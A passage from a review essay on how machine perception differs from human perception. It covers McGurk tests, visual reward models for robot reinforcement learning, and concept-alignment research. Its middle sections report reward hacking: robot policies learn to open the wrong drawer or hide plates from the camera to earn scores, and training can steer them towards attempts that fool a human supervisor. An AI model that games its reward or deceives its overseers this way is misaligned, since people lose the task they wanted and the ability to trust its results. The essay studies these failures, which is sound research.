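Ma and colleagues ran a small human baseline but report no human results for combining these cues. The comparison with people therefore relies on older experiments with sight and touch, which are rather different from a picture and a line of typed characters.

### Hearing lips

In the McGurk effect, a recording of someone saying "ba" accompanies a video of a mouth saying "ga", and many people hear "da". Portillo López (2026), in *Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise*, tested this on AV-HuBERT, a speech-recognition model that uses both sound and lip movements. The model processed 25 such clips, and each of 44 people judged one clip:

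| Answer | AV-HuBERT | People |
|---|---|---|
| "da" (fused) | 17 of 25 (68.0%) | 21 of 44 (47.7%) |
| "ba" (the sound) | 8 of 25 (32.0%) | 14 of 44 (31.8%) |
| "ga" (the lips) | 0 | 6 of 44 (13.6%) |
| "pa" | 0 | 3 of 44 (6.8%) |

When the sound and lips were both "ba", the model answered "da" only once in 25 clips, so the fused answers come from the conflict between sound and lips. Portillo López concludes that the model gives sound the same weight as people do but fuses too often. The samples are too small to support either claim. The 95% interval for the difference in fused answers between the model and people runs from about −3 to +44 percentage points. The percentages of answers that followed the sound were nearly identical, but the true difference could be more than 20 points in either direction.

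Portillo López also contrasts the model's rigid answers with people's varied ones. But this compares one model with 44 individuals, and people differ widely in how susceptible they are to the effect. Testing whether the model is unusually rigid would require giving each person all 25 clips.

Models that answer in words seem to fail in a different way, by neglecting the sound. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, found useful information about sounds in a model's intermediate layers, but later layers favoured the image when image and sound conflicted. *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (2025) similarly reports that models fail to detect when a video has lost its sound, and answer from the picture. In a McGurk test, a model that ignored the sound would answer "ga", as only 14% of people did.

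The same weakness appears when sound and vision don't conflict. People tend to match the made-up word "bouba" with a rounded shape and "kiki" with a pointed one. In *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026), models that accept both sound and images gave such shapes ratings that correlated closely with people's (0.94 to 0.97), but the three open models didn't reliably match the shapes with the spoken words. One of the three, Gemma4-E4B, always chose the shape that the prompt listed first.

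## Goals specified through perception: which differences matter

People can give a robot a goal in a few words, such as "the table is clear". To train the robot by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and does more of whatever earns a reward, someone has to turn those words into a number. A person could watch and score every attempt, but training takes thousands of them. A visual reward model does the scoring instead:

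1. The robot's policy, the program that chooses its movements, makes an attempt while a camera films it.
2. The reward model receives frames from the video, along with the instruction.
3. It outputs a score. This may be the probability that the attempt succeeded, or a progress score from 1 (nothing relevant has changed) to 5 (the task is complete).
4. The training algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring attempts become more common, and the cycle starts again.

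The real table affects training only through the images and the score. If the robot pushes the plates out of the camera's view and the reward model gives the empty tabletop a 5, training will teach the robot to push plates out of view. A common form of training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. The best policy under that rule is

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

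where β is the strength of the penalty. The smaller β is, the harder training pursues the reward.

### An accurate detector that mostly rewards failures

Suppose a success detector has a sensitivity of 90% (it rewards 90% of successes) and a specificity of 99% (it gives no reward to 99% of failures). It watches 100,000 attempts by a robot that has barely started learning, and 100 of them succeed:

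| | Reward | No reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Failures | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

The detector classifies about 99% of the attempts correctly, but 999 of its 1,089 rewards, or about 92%, go to failures. Successes are so rare at this stage that a 1% error rate on failures produces far more mistaken rewards than correct ones.

Whether this ruins the training depends on why the detector makes mistakes. If the false rewards are random, the robot can't learn to earn them. Succeeding earns 0.9 on average and failing earns 0.01, so with β = 0.1 the formula raises the success rate from 0.1% to 88%. But if all 999 false rewards come from pushing plates out of view, and the detector rewards this every time, that behaviour earns 1, slightly more than success does, and the robot already does it ten times as often. With the same β, 96% of attempts then push plates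 out of view and only 3.5% succeed. Both detectors have the same sensitivity and specificity on the original attempts.

### Scoring mistakes and contradictory scores

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) tested 22 VLMs on 2,831 videos of real robots with human-verified progress scores. GPT-5 mini's scores were off by 0.69 points on average, GPT-5's by 0.81, and those of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, by 0.91. The researchers' own 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 45,000 scored videos, had the lowest average error, 0.67. These averages don't show whether scores were too high or too low. Giving four successes a 4 instead of a 5 adds up to the same error as giving one failure a 5 instead of a 1, but the mistake on the failure is much worse for training.

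For example, Gemini mistakenly gave a robot arm 5 out of 5 for pulling out a drawer when the arm had collapsed beside it and the drawer had stayed shut. When the arm did open the drawer, Gemini gave it 2. Gemini also gave the arm 5 for putting a toy monkey on a towel when it was holding the monkey in the air above the towel.

Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot with different sources of reward. The table shows how often it succeeded in 20 trials of each task:

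| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With so few trials, the gap between 50% and 75% could be chance. Gemini's failure on the monkey task is too large for that.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, report a more extreme case. They trained a simulated robot arm on an assembly task, with an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL as the only source of reward. The VLM often labeled the attempt successful while the arm was still picking up the nut it had to assemble. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

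Their remedy changes only the instruction. A second VLM proposes new wordings, and a program tests each one on clips from a few successful demonstrations. It keeps the wording that maximises

share of failures recognised + 0.01 × share of successes recognised

On a task that involved moving a can, the new wording cut false positives from 26.1% to 0% but also cut recognised successes from 100% to 68.8%. Policies trained with the new wording still learned the task better. This makes sense because, at these rates, the old wording would reward 100 successes and about 26,000 failures in the example above, while the new wording would reward 69 successes and no failures. However, every failure in the test clips was a successful attempt that had not yet finished, so the 0% doesn't cover other failures, such as a robot picking up the wrong can.

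The wording of an instruction can matter even when its meaning stays the same. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (RoboRMBench)*, paired 2,390 of the RoboReward videos with 21,673 paraphrased instructions, about nine per video. Some paraphrases swapped words, some rearranged the sentence, and some described the desired result instead of the action. Three language models checked each paraphrase, and the researchers discarded it if any of them saw a change in meaning. They then counted how often a model gave the same video both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5):

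| Model | Words swapped | Sentence rearranged | Action and result exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| RoboReward 8B | 3% | 10% | 11% |

Larger models were not more consistent, and explicit reasoning helped some models and hurt others. RoboReward 8B's consistency may come partly from training on similar videos. A model could also pass this test by giving every video a 3, so consistency alone isn't enough.

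Still, the contradictions seem to matter for choosing good behaviour. When 11 models each picked the best of 20 videos of a task, the models that contradicted themselves more made worse choices (a correlation of 0.88). Better models may simply contradict themselves less and also choose better, but average scoring error doesn't explain the whole pattern, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the same average error and Claude chose much better videos.

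### Learning to open the wrong drawer

A reward model can also pass the usual checks while it teaches the wrong thing. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, had a simulated robot learn to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before this training it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and in another 14.1% it failed but pulled the upper drawer further open. The researchers trained copies of the robot on different rewards, including a reward model called Robometer. The changes, in percentage points, were:

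| Reward | Task success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion, measured in the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Judged by the success rate alone, Robometer appears to work, and checking its overall accuracy beforehand wouldn't have revealed the problem. Robometer scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but this drops to 54%, close to chance, when the failure involves the wrong drawer. The overall figure is high because wrong-drawer failures are only about 17% of all failures, and most of the others accomplish little and score low.

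The formula for the best policy explains the result. When training gives the reward little weight, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average of the outcomes it can replace. Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, so both successes and wrong-drawer failures were bound to become more common.

This rule needs only the untrained robot's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could use it to predict how training would go. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube and ignore a decoy. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes picked up from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. The rule predicted that training would go wrong only when a near-red decoy stood in that position. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The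 rule was right for all nine sets of training runs, and the researchers had made seven of the predictions before training.

They also tested the drawer policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials per reward. The wrong-drawer failure rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion.

Their fix is to put every object not named in the instruction back in its original place and render each simulated attempt again. A robot that wrongly opened the upper drawer then appears to have done nothing and scores low. Training on these scores raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. This works well if the instruction names everything that should move, but "the table is clear" doesn't name the plates, so a literal version of the fix would put them all back.

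The problem also arises outside robotics. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that learn to answer questions about images, and warns that their reward can rise while their real performance stays flat or falls.

### Different concepts or bad eyesight?

Some of these failures are perceptual errors about what happened in the video. When Lee and colleagues asked Gemini to describe the attempt with the closed drawer, it described the gripper's fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling. For the monkey, it described the gripper placing the toy on the cloth. Full marks would have been reasonable if those things had happened. Gemini seems to have interpreted "pull the drawer out" roughly as people do, but misjudged the events. Lee and colleagues asked for the descriptions separately, though, so they may not reflect what produced the scores.

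Robometer's problem with drawers looks more like a difference in concepts. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer. It can evidently distinguish the two drawers, since it scores them differently, but the name in the instruction has too little influence on the score. In the thin sense of "concept" used here, Robometer's category "the named drawer is open" includes events that a person would exclude.

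The VLM in the assembly task used too loose a standard for "done". A more explicit instruction eliminated its false positives on the demonstrations, so it could detect the relevant difference when told what to check. By Firestone's distinction, that is a failure of performance more than of competence. Gumbsch and colleagues also found that an instruction sometimes worked better if it called a blue stick red, apparently because of how the gripper lined up with the stick in the image. In that case, the wrong color word compensated for a perceptual error.

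Visual perception can't explain the paraphrase results, because the video stayed the same. The models that gave contradictory answers had no single standard for the goal, so it is hard to say what their concept of it was.

Although training exploits all these errors in the same way, they need different repairs. Another camera or a sharper image may fix a perceptual error, but a clearer picture of the upper drawer won't help a reward model that accepts any drawer.

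### Which differences do damage

The consequences depend mainly on what the agent can do and what its attempts look like to the reward model.

- False positives that the agent can reach are the most dangerous. A robot in front of an ordinary camera is unlikely to produce a noise-like metamer, but it opened the wrong drawer in 14% of its first attempts. An agent that controls what appears on a screen could reach many more strange images than a robot arm could.
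- Changes that the reward model ignores cost the agent nothing, so training does nothing to prevent them. After training on Robometer, the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer rose by 15.7 points, more than the 10.9-point rise in wrong-drawer failures, because some successful attempts opened it too. A robot might similarly clear a table and scratch it.
- Some cues go together with the goal in familiar settings and separate in new ones. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, cite a network that had learned to call snow "wolf" because its photographs of wolves had snow in the background. The preference of standard CNNs for texture over shape is the same kind of risk. The agent itself can separate the cues, since it keeps trying new things.
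- A reward model can represent the goal at the wrong level of abstraction. If it accepts any drawer, its category is too broad. A category can also be too narrow. A reward model that calls a table clear only when it is completely bare would teach the robot to take away the vase.
- Something can look done without being done, like the monkey above the towel. In the experiment with classic illusions, models gave very different answers depending on whether the question said "looks" or "actually", so a goal's wording should state which one it means. But a person who saw only an empty tabletop could also miss plates just outside the picture. Human concepts don't help there, and the reward needs other evidence, such as a second camera.

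Many other differences are mostly harmless. If a reward model scores everything half a point too low, the formula gives the same policy, because the constant cancels out. Even sizeable errors can be tolerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score was off by about a full point, yet it chose better videos than the ten other models did. The can experiment suggests that missed successes slow learning but rarely send it in the wrong direction. They do harm if the reward model consistently misses one good way of doing the task, because the robot will then abandon that method. Whether a reward model treats a lion as more similar to a dolphin or to a patch of grass also hardly matters for clearing a table.

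### Why human errors are a poor target

A model scores higher on error consistency (κ) when it fails on the same images as people. This helps test whether the model sees as people do, but a reward model that copies human mistakes is harder to supervise.

Suppose a person reviews the 999 failures that the detector rewarded, and misses 10% of failures. If the person's mistakes are independent of the detector's, the person misses about 100 of the 999. If the detector accepts only failures that the person would also accept, the person misses all 999. Training would then steer the robot towards attempts that fool its supervisor. Goel and colleagues raise a similar worry about language models that supervise one another. Lee and colleagues note that people easily catch the simple mistakes VLMs make as reward models. This is an advantage of mistakes that aren't human-like.

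Nobody seems to have tested this directly with visual reward models, but the conclusion is hard to avoid. People want a reward model to match the judgement they would reach after inspecting the table carefully, whereas the human answers in most recognition experiments come from a 200-millisecond glimpse. A reward model should agree with people on what counts as a clear table, but ideally it would also detect the glass that they overlook at a glance.

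### Do concepts have to come before values?

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues argue that machines must share people's concepts before anyone can align the machines' values. They compare this to a child and an adult dividing juice. The child thinks a tall glass holds more juice than a wide one containing the same amount, so the two can't agree on how to split it fairly, even if both want to.

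An earlier paper makes part of this argument formal. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, start from inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the reward that someone is pursuing. The standard method computes

P(reward | path) ∝ P(path | reward) × P(reward)

and assumes that the person plans with a correct picture of the world. Rane and colleagues infer the person's picture as well, which they call a construal:

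P(reward, construal | path) ∝ P(path | reward, construal) × P(reward, construal)

Their example is Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through unlocked buildings, but she doesn't know they are unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. The standard method leads to the conclusion that she prefers fast food.

They also cite a bound, from earlier work by Viano and colleagues, on how far apart the results of the two methods can be:

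gap ≤ γ × R / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

R is the largest possible reward, γ is how much each future step counts relative to the one before, and the mismatch is the largest difference between what an action does and what the person thinks it does. The factor multiplying R and the mismatch is 90 when γ = 0.9 and 9,900 when γ = 0.99. The damage can therefore be very large for goals far in the future, although the bound is only an upper limit and the actual damage may be smaller.

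In the experiment, simulated people walked through three mazes with a pink and a yellow goal. Some blocks had notches that a person could walk through if they noticed them. In the hardest case, the person preferred pink but overlooked the notches, so they reached pink in one maze and went to yellow in the other two. The standard method inferred with high confidence that they preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. Of 100 participants, 70% also got this case right, and 98% or 99% got each of the three easier ones right. Human judgements correlated at 0.970 with the joint method and at 0.757 with the standard one, but each correlation is based on only four cases. Participants had also read in the instructions that people might overlook the notches, which pointed them towards the right explanation.

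The result supports a weaker claim than the title makes. Alice and the machine agree on what a bakery is, but she is missing a fact about the buildings. The machine has to model her mistaken belief without adopting it, and it should treat human perceptual errors in general the same way.

The psychophysical experiments support the premise of the 2024 paper, since two observers can agree on how to label ordinary photographs but categorize a cat with elephant skin differently. They don't show that shared concepts are a strict "prerequisite". RoboReward 8B is an imperfect judge, but training with its rewards still raised a real robot's success rate on a drawer task from 10% to 80%. Partly shared concepts can be good enough for specifying a goal, provided that training doesn't lead the robot into cases where the concepts differ.

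### Human-like similarity and safer learning

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, make the more modest claim that human-like representations help but are not sufficient. Their agent learns people's moral ratings of 50 actions described in text. At each of 1,000 steps, it chooses one of ten actions, receives roughly the score people gave that action, and adjusts its estimates for similar actions. After a penalty for stealing candy, it should avoid other kinds of theft without trying them. It learns on 25 of the actions, and the researchers then test it on the other 25.

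The agent took its similarities from one of 20 language models. The more closely these matched human similarity judgements, the higher the agent scored and the fewer immoral actions it took, both while learning and on the new actions. The researchers also moved each model's similarities step by step towards the human ones, and this improved the results for every model. That is better evidence than the correlation alone that a closer match causes better results. The pattern held for most of ten values, including honesty and fairness.

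When chat models chose the actions themselves, however, the correlation between human-like similarity and score was only 0.1. Most of the models took less than one immoral action on average, and Wynn and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to the task being too easy.

This experiment didn't involve images. In AligNet, the closest visual parallel, human similarity judgements only slightly improved networks' ability to learn new categories from one example. Human-like similarity wouldn't necessarily prevent the drawer failure, either. People would surely say that opening the upper drawer looks very similar to opening the middle one. An agent that generalises by similarity would extend the reward from one to the other, unless it also learned that the difference between them is what matters in the instruction.

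### Will capable learners converge on the same concepts?

If every good learner ends up with much the same concepts, the problem may go away as models improve. John Wentworth proposes a version of this idea in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He argues that for most physical systems, only a small summary of their details matters at a distance. To someone across the room, for example, a chair's shape and position matter, but the arrangement of its atoms doesn't. He proposes that these summaries are the concepts people use, and that very different kinds of mind should learn roughly the same ones. He says this would greatly simplify alignment. *Natural Abstractions*, a later review of his programme, proves several of its theoretical results but criticises its progress and relevance to alignment.

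In a comment under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a reader reasonably objects that the world may contain many useful abstractions but no unique set, and that alignment becomes much easier only if the machine uses the same ones as people.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it, models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow and improve, even across images and text, because they all approximate the structure of the same world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says researchers don't agree on what the models converge to.

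Part of the evidence depends on how researchers measure similarity. Local measures check whether two models give each item the same nearest neighbours, while global measures compare the whole arrangement of items. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected such measures for the similarity that arises by chance, which can be higher in large models. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), agreement on neighbours still grew with model size after this correction, but the growth in global similarity mostly disappeared. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues reply that the correction can remove the global trend because it works on the best match over many layers, and they conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

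Models could converge with one another without converging with people, and psychophysical results on whether they converge with people are mixed. Larger and more varied training sets have brought networks closer to people on several tests, and four VLMs reached the human ceiling on silhouettes. But networks with higher ImageNet accuracy resembled monkeys' visual processing less, and 17 adversarially trained networks agreed with people no better than with one another on controversial images. Metamers are also hard to reconcile with any strong version of the hypothesis, since most of what a network ignores is specific to that network.

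The odd-one-out experiments fit local convergence better than global convergence. Before AligNet training, a vision transformer did about as well as people when two of the images came from one category, though its ImageNet labels helped it there. It did far worse when the three images showed broadly different things.

Even a model that has learned every human concept still has to apply the right one to each instruction. Robometer failed to do this with the drawers.
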